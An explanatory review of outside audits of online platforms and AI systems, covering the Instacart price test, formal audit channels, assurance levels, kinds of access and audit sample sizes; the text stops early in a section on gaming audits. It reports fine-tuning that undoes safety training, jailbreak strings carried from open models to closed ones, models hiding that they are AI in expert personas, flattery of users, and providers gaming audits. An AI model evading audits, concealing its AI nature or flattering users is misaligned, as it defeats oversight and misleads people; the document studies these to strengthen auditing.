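# Outside audits of online platforms and AI systems: do formal channels improve the systems and public trust?

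## What is a formal channel for outside scrutiny, and how could it change a system?

An outside audit is a systematic test of a system or company, against a stated claim or standard, by people who do not work for the company. Academics, journalists, campaign groups and hired firms audit online platforms (shops, social networks, search engines) and artificial intelligence (AI) systems, usually to find out whether a product discriminates, exposes people to harm or falls short of its maker's promises. Some auditors use the product as any customer could. Others go through a formal channel, a standing arrangement set up by the company or by law for outsiders to get access, report findings or receive a reply.

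In September 2025, for example, 437 volunteers tested Instacart, a large US grocery delivery platform, without the company's agreement. The advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative worked out the procedure with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the nonprofit newsroom More Perfect Union, and describes it in *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). Volunteers chose the same store, put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts at the same time, took screenshots of the prices and left without paying. The researchers threw out incomplete and mistaken submissions. In the remaining 193, 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. At one Safeway store in Washington, D.C., the same dozen eggs had five different prices, from $3.99 to $4.79.

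Instacart first disputed the findings, writing in a blog post that retailers were running short, randomised price tests and that nobody used personal data to set prices. The auditors had no evidence against that, as they had found no meaningful link between price and age, race, gender or income. But on 22 December 2025, thirteen days after the findings came out, the company ended item price tests, promising that "from now on, Instacart will not support any item price testing services" (Fortune, 2025).

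### Quality, trust and the word "audit"

Improving a system and increasing public trust in it are separate outcomes. System quality is the deployed system's measured accuracy, fairness, safety or security. Public trust is how much people say or show they rely on a system or company. Trustworthiness is how much the system or company deserves that reliance, regardless of what people believe. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want audits to produce "well-calibrated trust", meaning that people rely on a product about as much as it deserves.

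A shallow audit can also do harm by making people comfortable with a bad product, so that public trust rises but nobody is better off. This is usually called audit washing. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, cites the example of hiring tools in New York City, where auditors can comply with the city's law without fully assessing bias.

Specialists disagree about what counts as an audit. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, took the term from US housing research of the 1970s, in which government economists tested for racial discrimination, and from experiments that send employers equivalent résumés under different names. The regulatory sense is stricter. Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar, in *Making Audits Meaningful*, limit the term to formal examinations and exclude researchers' bulk data collection, partly because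 formal rules give an audit credibility with companies and the public. For the most advanced AI systems, Brundage and colleagues also require deep access to non-public information. Definitions this strict would exclude the Instacart volunteers and make it impossible to compare formal channels with informal scrutiny.

### Three routes, and who does the auditing

The Instacart test was an uninvited audit because the volunteers had only public access and no agreement with the company. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, uses the blunter term "non-consensual".

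A company can also invite outside scrutiny voluntarily. In 2021, Twitter published the code of an algorithm behind its image previews and ran an "algorithmic bias bounty", a contest for outsiders to find biases in it, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). Finally, the law can require audits. New York City has required independent audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required yearly audits of platforms with more than 45 million users since 2024, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025).

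None of these routes determines who does the audit. An internal auditor works for the company but not on the team that built the product. A commissioned auditor works for an outside firm that the company chooses and pays. An independent auditor has no contract with the company and chooses what to audit. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) classes any auditor under contract to the company as internal, including the DSA's "independent auditors", since a law can require an audit and still let the company choose and pay the auditor.

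HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set the scope itself. Critics later accused HireVue of misrepresenting the analysis. The company announced changes, including an end to facial analysis in its tools, but only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

### How auditors test a system

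Most of the methods come from a list by Sandvig and colleagues. In a code review, the auditor reads the source code, or a plain description of it, to learn what goal the designers set for the system. It is much harder to tell from the code how the system affects people. No programmer writes an explicit instruction to discriminate illegally, and harm often arises only when the code runs on particular data. When Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed publicly about what it did.

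Scraping means running a script that repeatedly requests pages or search results and saves them. It suits questions about what a site displays, though a small layout change can break the script. Automated test accounts, or "sock puppets", pose as a chosen type of user, such as a 13-year-old. The auditor controls the profile exactly, but the account only imitates a real user. Both methods need only black-box access (the ability to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more), which limits what an auditor can establish about causes.

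In data donation, real users hand over their own records. The Uber study relied on data that drivers had obtained through their legal right to see what a company holds about them. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, rates donated data above simulated users because it reflects what people experienced, but the people who volunteer may not represent all users. The Instacart test used a similar method, a crowdsourced audit, in which volunteers carried out set tasks.

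Interviews and document review can show what a company's policies are and how staff apply them, which tests of outputs cannot. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) advises regulators to use both, because a technical audit alone is not enough for an inspection.

### From access to public belief

Audits produce information, as Diakopoulos stresses, and a system changes only if other people understand that information and act on it. For an audit to make products safer and change public opinion of them, eight steps must succeed in sequence.

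| Link | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Access | A list of the accounts, data, code or staff that the auditor could actually reach |
| Finding | A result that other people could reproduce with the same method |
| Report | A dated document that names the system and reaches somebody able to act |
| Response | A reply or decision by the company, a regulator or a court |
| Fix | A specific change to the deployed system, with a date and a scope |
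| Re-test | The same test, which outsiders repeat after the change |
| Fewer harms | A fall in losses, wrongful refusals or injuries among real users |
| Changed public belief | Surveys or behaviour from before and after people learn of the audit |

Even a government order may not give outside auditors the access they need. In 2012 the FTC required Facebook to submit to outside audits of how it oversaw app developers' security practices. According to Bloch-Wehba and colleagues, the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, referred in its report only to Facebook's public policies. Auditors can also face legal risk. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) warn in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* that auditors without a right to audit, from the law or from the platform, risk prosecution whatever they find.

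A finding breaks when something other than the system explains it. Grocery prices move over time, so the Instacart volunteers all shopped at the same moment; had they spread the work over a week, the 74% would mean little. Showing that a system is clean is harder than showing a fault. Le Merrer and colleagues imagine a flight search site that promises to rank flights by price. One dearer flight above a cheaper one proves a breach, whereas a search that turns up nothing gives only a statistical guarantee, unless it covers every possible query. (Three hundred random queries without a fault still leave room, at 95% confidence, for a fault rate of about 1%.)

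Many reports never reach anyone who can act on them. Birhane and colleagues found that academic auditors rarely demand concrete changes when they report their results, and that at least one law firm that audits AI for clients markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential". Even when a report reaches the company, the company can ignore it, dispute it or retaliate against the auditor.

A company's fix may address only part of what an audit found. Instacart told Consumer Reports that retailers and food brands could still test promotions and discounts (*Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*). The auditors had recorded prices after discounts, so a repeat of their test could still find several prices for the same box of cereal even if Instacart kept its promise to end pricing tests.

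Without a re-test, the public has only the company's word that a problem is fixed. In April 2025 the campaign group Global Witness told TikTok that its app was steering children's accounts towards sexual content, and TikTok said it took immediate action. In late July and August the researchers set up four accounts as 13-year-olds, switched on the app's "restricted mode" and got sexual search suggestions again, according to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*. TikTok had also announced new moderation practices after a poor result in May 2024 on election disinformation in advertisements, and Global Witness (2024) found it still failing six months later, before Ireland's general election. Outsiders cannot tell from either pair of tests whether TikTok changed too little, fixed only the examples it was shown, or made a fix that later stopped working.

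The Instacart auditors did not go on to measure harm. They applied the average 7% spread in basket totals to the roughly $17,400 that Instacart says a family of four spends on groceries in a year, and got a possible "cost swing" of about $1,200. Instacart called this completely wrong, and its position is the stronger one on this point. If the platform assigns prices at random and for short periods, a family gets the low price about as often as the high one, and most of the swing cancels out over a year. Auditors would get better evidence by following particular people. In the Netherlands, outside auditors working with data from the student finance agency DUO showed that its algorithm for checking grants discriminated, and *Can AI be Auditable?* reports that the people affected obtained recourse.

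Public opinion of a company can change as soon as an audit report comes out, even if the company fixes nothing, and it can worsen while the product improves. Instacart conceded that its tests had left "some people questioning the prices they see", but that is the company's impression of its customers. To measure the change, researchers would have to survey shoppers before and after the report, or compare people who had heard of the audit with people who had not.

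### The missing comparison group

Suppose a re-test comes back clean. To credit the audit, one still needs an estimate of what the company would have done without it. The standard method compares two changes:

effect = (audited after − audited before) − (unaudited after − unaudited before)

In a hypothetical example, an audited product's error rate falls from 20% to 8%, while the rate for similar unaudited products falls from 20% to 12%. The audited product improved by 12 percentage points and the others by 8, so the estimated effect of the audit is 4 points. This estimate is valid only if both would have improved equally without the audit. For online platforms and AI systems, there is often no comparison group, or it differs from the audited group in the way that matters most.

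The effect of auditing is hard to measure partly because companies choose whether to let auditors in. A company that volunteers may already be more careful, or may expect to pass, so comparing it with companies that don't volunteer can't isolate the effect of the audit. Uninvited audits have the opposite bias. Journalists often start from tips and so test systems that somebody already suspects, and a product tested when it is performing unusually badly will tend to look better next time even if nobody changes it. Choosing at random which companies to audit would remove both problems.

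Systems also change for reasons unrelated to audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them. Srba (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, traces current audit methods under the DSA to financial reporting and IT controls, where the subject of an audit changes fairly little. A developer that replaces its model every few months will remove some faults and add others regardless of what audits find.

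Counting past successes does not solve this problem. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, campaigners, regulators and consultancies. They concluded that only some audits led to accountability, and that journalists had the most impact. But for journalism they examined two of the most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, and they counted media coverage as a kind of impact. Comparing famous newsrooms with ordinary conference papers does not show how often either kind of audit succeeds.

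Even in the Instacart case, where the timing is easy to trace, the cause of the reversal is partly uncertain. Consumer Reports credits the joint investigation with prompting it. But within two weeks of publication, a senator had announced a bill against personalised pricing, at least 12 members of Congress had written to the company or the FTC, and Reuters had reported an FTC investigation. Most of that pressure began with the audit, so it seems fair to credit the audit and the pressure together. Whether the report alone would have moved the company is unknown. Rival companies that faced no such pressure might once have served as a comparison. But in October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, DoorDash, Uber and Walmart, to explain how they set prices, as James (2026) reported in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*. The order is a market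 study and accuses nobody of breaking the law, but any rival that drops its price tests now may be reacting to the FTC as well as the audit.

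## What are the arguments for and against formal channels?

It is not obvious that outside audits need formal channels, since Instacart ended its price tests after an audit it never agreed to. Researchers who study platforms argue for formal channels because terms of service forbid the methods an audit needs. Those who study AI developers argue that the most important facts are visible only inside the company.

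### The contract problem

Anyone who opens an account on a platform accepts its terms of service, a contract that the platform writes. The terms often ban scraping and automated accounts. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2023) quotes the terms of ResearchGate, a social network for academics, which forbid any "robot, spider, scraper" without written permission. TikTok allowed scraping for non-commercial purposes in 2021 but had banned all scraping by the end of 2022.

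Vaccaro, Karahalios, Sandvig and colleagues took up the problem of research and terms-of-service compliance in 2015. Fiesler (2020), in *No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers*, cites their paper when calling it an open question whether researchers may break the terms to collect data. Sandvig went further in a 2021 keynote that argued for a "right to audit", which Urman and colleagues summarise and partly dispute. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

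1. To learn how a platform treats different people, outsiders usually need automated collection or invented accounts.
2. The terms of service forbid both.
3. Platforms seldom give written permission, and they can punish researchers who go ahead without it.
4. So a researcher must break the contract or drop the study.
5. Some of the studies that researchers drop would have served the public.
6. Researchers therefore need a right to audit that no terms of service can take away.

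Premise 3 still holds after a legal victory. In March 2020 a US court ruled, in a case brought by Sandvig, that creating fictitious accounts on employment sites is not a crime. But *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) reports that judges who narrowed the US anti-hacking law also said platforms could still sue over breaches of their terms. A researcher who would win such a case may be unable to pay for the defence. Platforms can also close researchers' accounts, as Meta did to Laura Edelson and others at New York University who had gathered data on its handling of political advertising.

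The premises are less accurate about what companies actually object to. One of the three authors asked a website's owners for permission to scrape it, and they were surprised to be asked, although their own terms prohibited scraping. A representative of a large platform told another research team that the company didn't object to their scraping and kept the ban only to stop commercial rivals. A different platform agreed twice, but its legal department then advised against putting the answer in writing. Such private tolerance helps a tenured professor more than someone on a one-year contract whose university won't promise to defend them.

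Sandvig also argues that the right to audit should be uncontroversial, because an audit places almost no burden on a large platform and researchers act in the public interest. Urman and colleagues reasonably object that researchers are not one benevolent group. Bernstein, in *Terms of Service, Ethics and Bias*, recalls that researchers at AOL released supposedly anonymous search logs for more than half a million people, some of whom The New York Times then identified. Conversely, Bernstein notes that a study that stored Facebook data for more than 24 hours, with each user's consent, could be entirely ethical and still break Facebook's rules. Compliance with terms of service is therefore a poor guide to whether research is ethical, and a right to audit would need its own privacy conditions.

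The argument also supports some formal channels much better than others. TikTok offers researchers an official data feed, but its research terms confine them to that feed and ban scraping. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) points out that checking whether the feed is complete requires comparing it with scraped data. So a channel that the company controls can bring back the original problem. A legal right works better, at least in principle. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) used automated accounts, possibly in breach of TikTok's terms, and defended this by reading the DSA as permitting it for research on systemic risks.

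Outsiders can't scrape or query some systems, such as a bank's lending model or a government's visa-screening software. Urman and colleagues think this is why independent audits are rare in those fields. The Dutch audit of student grant checks was possible because the auditors had the agency's data.

### Claims that outsiders can check

An unlimited right to scrape would reveal little about how an AI company guards its models or what it tested before a release. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) note in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, but these were not binding and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed them. They add that airline passengers trust a plane because of the laws, norms and institutions around it, not because of the manufacturer's publicity.

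The report's remedy is for developers to make verifiable claims, which are statements that could turn out false and that evidence can make more or less likely. "Outside testers spent two weeks trying to extract customer data from this model and failed" is such a claim, unlike "We take safety seriously." The report proposes four institutional mechanisms for producing this evidence, each aimed at a different obstacle.

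Developers have good reasons to protect trade secrets, personal data and details that would help people misuse a system, but the same secrecy lets them avoid scrutiny. A third-party auditor with privileged access can examine the private material and report publicly whether the developer's claims are accurate.

**Red teaming** deals with risks the developer has not thought of. A red team attacks a system using the methods a real attacker would use. Brundage and colleagues want companies to share their red-teaming techniques, and warn that if everyone attacks in the same way, the industry could develop a false sense of security.

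With **bounties**, a company pays outsiders to report bias or safety faults and gives them a place to send reports. Outsiders otherwise have little reason to look for these problems and no formal way to report them. Companies have paid many millions of dollars for reports of computer security flaws, which is some evidence that people will go to the company first if it pays them.

Companies mainly publish good news because a company that publishes its own failures takes all the embarrassment, while competitors and users get most of the benefit. A neutral incident-sharing organisation could address this by collecting reports in confidence and releasing them without naming the companies.

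Of these, only auditing is designed to confirm a claim. Red teams and bounty hunters can prove that a fault exists, but not that there are none. Even so, the 2020 recommendation on auditing was only to set up a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits.

Brundage and colleagues also concede that some important claims can't be verified, and that governments still have to give developers reasons to behave well. They define "trust" as confidence that rests on evidence about a claim. This excludes confidence that comes from advertising or a reassuring logo, so the definition can't be used to predict how the public will react to an audit.

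### Four levels of assurance

Six years later, Brundage and colleagues made a larger proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

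An audit should cover the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. Suppose a developer defends its public chatbot well but stores the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the chatbot's safeguards.

The proposal has two main motives. The first is to make systems safer and more secure. Outsiders notice things that a close-knit team has stopped questioning, they don't share the company's deadline, and an auditor with several clients can carry good practice from one to another. The second is to make people more confident about using and investing in these systems. A hospital or a government department can't examine a frontier model itself, and without a shared assessment, a careless developer can make the same promises as a careful one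 for less money. If buyers can tell the two apart, developers have a financial reason to be careful.

Different motives for an audit don't always call for the same audit. A business choosing between two products needs less assurance than a government that suspects a rival of cheating on a treaty, so the paper uses a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

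| Level | Duration | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some filters switched off; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some system internals; safety files and decision records; interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model (white-box access); any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
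| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

A hypothetical example shows what an auditor must take on trust at each level. A company claims to run a fixed set of safety tests on every large model it trains.

At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system and reads what the company provides. The auditor has to trust that the documents describe what staff really do and that the company has disclosed all its models. If staff skip tests when a deadline is close, an AAL-1 audit will probably miss it.

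At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads the release records and asks staff in different departments how they make decisions. The auditor also checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results. The auditor still assumes that the unsampled parts of the company resemble the sampled ones, and that nobody is actively lying.

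At AAL-3, the auditor can look anywhere and tracks the company's use of computing power. A large secret training run would use computing power that no declared project explains. People relying on the audit must still trust the monitoring equipment and the computer chips, and assume that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

At AAL-4, several independently chosen teams check even those things. They offer rewards to whistleblowers and take hardware samples apart to look for tampering. A form of cheating that nobody has thought of, or an undiscovered weakness in well-studied cryptography, can still fool them.

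In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though possibly ready by late 2027 with heavy investment. So nobody could then carry out the audits meant to detect determined deception.

### What the arguments assume

Most of the case for frontier auditing consists of design proposals and analogies to other industries. Brundage and colleagues recount, for example, that the US made drug approval mandatory after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. This is good evidence that disasters lead to oversight, but it doesn't measure how much harm the oversight prevented. They acknowledge that their other examples are mixed. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors, and Boeing's 737 MAX crashed after regulators had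 let the company certify too much of its own work. They do cite cases in which government testers found problems that developers fixed before release. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work if audits became routine.

The early premises of the contract argument are better documented, since lawsuits, threats and account closures leave records. Premise 5 is harder to support because researchers who abandon an audit publish nothing, so the number of abandoned audits is unknown.

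Both arguments need several factual premises to be true:

- Outsiders with realistic access can find serious faults, and can tell a safe system from one they have not tested enough.
- Companies fix more when findings arrive through a formal channel than when they arrive through the press.
- Companies keep a voluntary channel open after it has embarrassed them.
- A legal duty gives auditors usable access as well as paperwork.
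- Auditors report bad news about the companies that pay them.
- People who hear about audits come to trust good systems more and bad systems less.

Nobody can settle any of these by reasoning about incentives, because the incentives point both ways.

### Objections and replies

Critics worry most about audit washing, in which a weak audit makes a careless company look trustworthy. A certificate is useful to buyers only if careless companies tend to fail the audit. Suppose 20 of 100 companies are careless and the other 80 all pass. If a lenient auditor also passes 16 of the careless companies, one in six certified companies is careless, barely better than the one in five a buyer would face with no audit. If a strict auditor passes only two of them, the figure drops to about one in forty.

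The 2026 reply is to print the assurance level, scope and any exclusions on every report, to withdraw the result when the system changes, and to create a body that inspects auditors and can revoke their accreditation. This body would be modeled on the board that the US set up to oversee company auditors after Enron. These measures would help expert readers, but they would do less about a press release that says "independently audited" but omits that the audit was AAL-1, a level that would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

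Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to let companies fix problems before publication. This is good for the product, but the published record then shows fewer problems than the auditor found. Unless the report lists the repaired faults, readers can't tell a company that fixed ten problems from one that had none.

Auditors can also come to depend on the company. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model. Independence rules in other professions often set a warning threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees from one client. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven equal clients to stay under 15%, in an industry with few such companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI. They also propose waiting periods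 for people who move between auditors and developers. Insurers, regulators or an industry levy, rather than the developer, could pay the auditors, but for now Brundage and colleagues recommend only research into these options because the evidence is limited. Uninvited auditors avoid this dependence but see only what the public sees.

Detailed reports of weaknesses can also help attackers. In computer security, the person who finds a fault customarily gives the company a fixed period to repair it before going public. This works less well for AI, where a known fault may have no ready repair. Brundage and colleagues argued in 2020 that accurate warnings can still be worth paying for in such cases, because users learn what to avoid. For frontier audits, they would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.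 Some secrecy seems unavoidable, but it means the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company.

Cost is the most practical objection. A small developer that can't afford even an AAL-1 audit might drop a product, and a careful company that volunteers for an audit pays for something its careless competitors skip. Making audits compulsory above some threshold removes that disadvantage but can lead more small developers to drop products. It can also require more audits than qualified people can perform, which encourages quick, shallow work. Auditors also face costs, including the risk of lawsuits, so Brundage and colleagues favour narrow safe harbours, which are promises or laws that protect good-faith testers.

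### Public or private auditors?

If private auditors are so exposed to pressure from their clients, governments could do the audits themselves. To work out when they should, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly in the US, in *Public vs Private Bodies*. They rated each industry on how uncertain and severe its risks are, how expensive it is to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Where these ratings were high and a few companies dominated the market, public bodies tended to do more of the auditing.

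Cybersecurity at nuclear plants is a clear case of direct government involvement, since public officials judge the evidence and help collect it. By contrast, private parties do most of this work for radio devices, which are far too numerous for a government to test individually and do limited harm when faulty.

Stein and colleagues derive a three-step procedure from these cases. The first step is to assess how critical the audit is. If the risks are poorly understood or the information is sensitive, the company should not choose its own auditor. The second is to identify who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access for the number of audits needed. The third is to choose the type of auditor that fits both answers. They conclude that, for advanced AI, public bodies should take a direct part in tests that require access to a model's internals and concern critical risks such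 as national security. Private auditors under public supervision could handle company governance, most security checks and standard benchmark tests.

The comparison describes what governments do but can't show that they are right to do it. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the regimes work. They assume instead that a regime performs well when the auditor suits the risk. Some of their measures are also crude, such as counting Google News results to gauge public concern.

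Brundage and colleagues (2026) prefer private auditors under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep specialists and adapt too slowly, and that spreading audits across many organisations keeps any one institution from gaining too much power over AI. The argument about power is reasonable, but the one about hiring looks weaker given their own figures. The UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff, compared with 21 to 50 people at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. The US equivalent had far less money, so budgets may be a bigger obstacle than anything inherent in government. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU would need hundreds of public auditing staff.

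Both camps want public supervision of private auditors, and Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 audits to need government involvement. They differ mainly over who should examine the most sensitive systems before audits reach that level. The case for public auditors is strongest while there are few frontier developers, because a small agency can keep up with a handful of companies but would struggle with fifty. Public ownership alone does not make an auditor independent. A government institute that tests models by voluntary agreement can lose its access just as a private one can, so Stein and colleagues want the law to guarantee access.

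## What can an outside auditor reliably find out?

An auditor can show that a product is able to misbehave by getting it to do so once. It is harder to find out how often it misbehaves, why, and what else is wrong with it, and much depends on the auditor's access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) take three categories of access from software testing and add a fourth for the information surrounding a system.

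### Kinds of access

Black-box access covers a system's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probability a model assigned to each word it might have produced next. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and the intermediate numbers it computes while answering, and lets the auditor train it further. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, source code, design documents, the company's own test results and technical help from its staff.

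| Access | What the auditor can conclude | A fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system fails on these inputs | A chatbot gives dangerous instructions if the request is phrased as a story |
| Grey-box | How close the system came to failing | A forbidden answer that never came up in testing but had a 1-in-5,000 chance each time |
| White-box | What the model can do, including what it normally refuses to do | A harmful skill that returns after a little extra training |
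| Outside-the-box | Where a fault came from, and what the company did about it | Images of child abuse in the training data |

An auditor with only the access in the row above would probably miss each of the last three faults. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests can suppress a harmful skill without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An auditor who can only chat with the model sees a refusal whether the skill is gone or only suppressed. The difference matters a lot if the company publishes the weights, loses them to a thief or lets customers retrain the model, and much less if the model stays unmodified on the company's servers.

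An auditor with black-box access also can't test the model separately from whatever the company has added to it. If a separate filter blocks every bad answer, the auditor can't tell whether the model itself is safe.

Outside-the-box access supplements the other kinds of access but does not rank above them. An auditor who had all of a model's weights would still need the training data to find the images, and one who had only documents would have no model to test. The Assurance Levels described earlier combine both kinds of access.

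White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which queries alone can't do without extra assumptions. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals but can't test every possible prompt. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal numbers. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. However, a weak classifier could miss information the model does use, and Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect.

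Auditors without privileged access can still get some of its benefits. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the internals of openly available models to construct strings of near-gibberish, then trying the same strings on the closed models.

Developers object to deeper access mainly because secrets could leak. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work on site in a secure room, as nuclear inspectors do, or send their tests to be run on the company's servers, so that the model's weights never leave the company. These arrangements seem to address the risk of theft, but they don't address a company's other reason for refusing, which is that the auditor might find something embarrassing.

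### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a fault occurs in a share *p* of uses, and an auditor tests *n* uses picked at random. Each test comes back clean with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of seeing no fault at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident of catching the fault at least once, the auditor needs that chance to be 5% or lower:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

This gives 299 tests for a fault in 1% of uses and 2,995 for a fault in 0.1%. The result is approximately 3 divided by *p*.

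Passing 299 tests is weak evidence that a system has no rare faults. A system that fails once in a thousand uses has a 74% chance of passing them all, yet at ten million uses a day it would fail 10,000 times daily. Le Merrer and colleagues suggest concluding that the fault rate is below 1/*N* after *N* queries without a fault. This is too generous for most purposes, because a system with exactly that fault rate has about a 37% chance of passing.

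The formula also requires independent tests that resemble real use. Auditors often generate thousands of prompts by filling in the blanks of a few templates. If a fault depends on the template and not on what fills the blanks, 3,000 prompts from 50 templates amount to only 50 tests, and the audit has about a 60% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of templates.

An auditor may also miss a fault because it appears only in uses the auditor never tests. *Self transparency failures in expert persona LLMs* reports 19,200 trials in which 16 language models, each assigned various roles, answered questions about where their expertise came from. The models almost always disclosed that they were AI in the control roles but did so far less often in professional roles. An audit that tested only the control roles would have missed this difference, however many tests it ran.

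Machine-generated test questions have a similar weakness. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, studied how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI. The questions people asked were far more diverse than machine-generated ones, and people were much less likely to ask outright in dating scenarios. An auditor using machine-generated questions would underestimate how much real conversations vary.

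Audits can also overstate how often a system fails, because auditors often adjust a scenario until the model does something bad. The AI developer Anthropic advises caution with the failure rates from its own searches of this kind, partly because the scenarios contain details tailored to the models under test. If one model fails more often than another, the auditors may not have found the version of the scenario that makes the second model fail. Such searches are still the quicker way to find rare faults, but an auditor who also wants a fault rate has to run a separate set of tests.

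### Letting the platform run the test

On social media, even a large random sample may not show what caused a pattern. If women see fewer advertisements for engineering jobs than men do, the platform's algorithm may be responsible, or other advertisers may have outbid the employer for women's attention. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) notes that researchers first found evidence of biased ad delivery in 2013 but did not attribute it to a platform's own algorithm until 2019.

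They propose to skip the guesswork by querying the relevance estimator, the algorithm that predicts how likely each user is to engage with a post or an ad. For a job ad, the audit would work like this:

1. The auditor recruits volunteers whose gender and qualifications are known, then uploads the ad with separate lists of men and women.
2. The platform calculates a relevance score for every volunteer, holding temporary factors such as the time of day constant.
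3. The platform counts how many people on each list received each score, adds random noise to the counts and returns them.
4. The auditor checks whether qualified women scored about the same as qualified men.

The design adds noise because scores can expose private facts. For example, a high score for a disability insurance ad suggests that the user is disabled or cares for someone who is. The design uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

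Noise makes small differences harder to see, so the auditor needs more volunteers. Imana and colleagues prove that it multiplies the number needed by at most 6.34, and typically by about 4. The typical figure comes from allotting half the permitted error to the noise and half to sampling, because halving the sampling error takes four times as many people. Their example has two groups and 100 possible scores, and the auditor wants 95% confidence and tolerates a gap of 20 percentage points. The audit needs 1,879 people per group, compared with 450 without the noise.

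The tolerance in that example is fairly lenient. By the same formula, a tolerance of 5 percentage points would require about 30,000 people per group. The test also compares the groups one score at a time, so it can miss a large overall difference. If women were spread evenly over scores 1 to 50 and men over 51 to 100, the groups would differ by only 2 percentage points at any single score, and the ad would pass. Imana and colleagues also describe comparing the share of each group above a given score, which would reveal the difference.

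They had not yet tried the design with a platform. It also assumes that the platform runs its real algorithm and reports the results truthfully. They defend this assumption by citing the heavy penalties Volkswagen paid for breaking emissions rules. But Volkswagen had programmed its cars to run cleaner in tests than on the road, so the same case shows a company gaming an official test despite the risk of penalties.

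### Gaming the audit

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were looking for scam advertisements in Meta's Ad Library, a searchable archive of the ads on its platforms. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams that came up. This removed those scams, but the regulators could no longer tell from their searches how many others remained.

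In theory, audits that compare two groups are easy to cheat. Suppose an auditor submits 400 test applications to a lender, half from men and half from women, and the law limits the gap between their approval rates. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by half a percentage point. A lender that is 1 point over the limit can pass by changing two answers, as Godinot and colleagues calculate, and one that is 10 points over can pass by changing 20. The larger gap is more worrying, because chance alone could easily hide a 1-point gap in a sample of 400.

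Several proofs set out what an auditor can't do about this.

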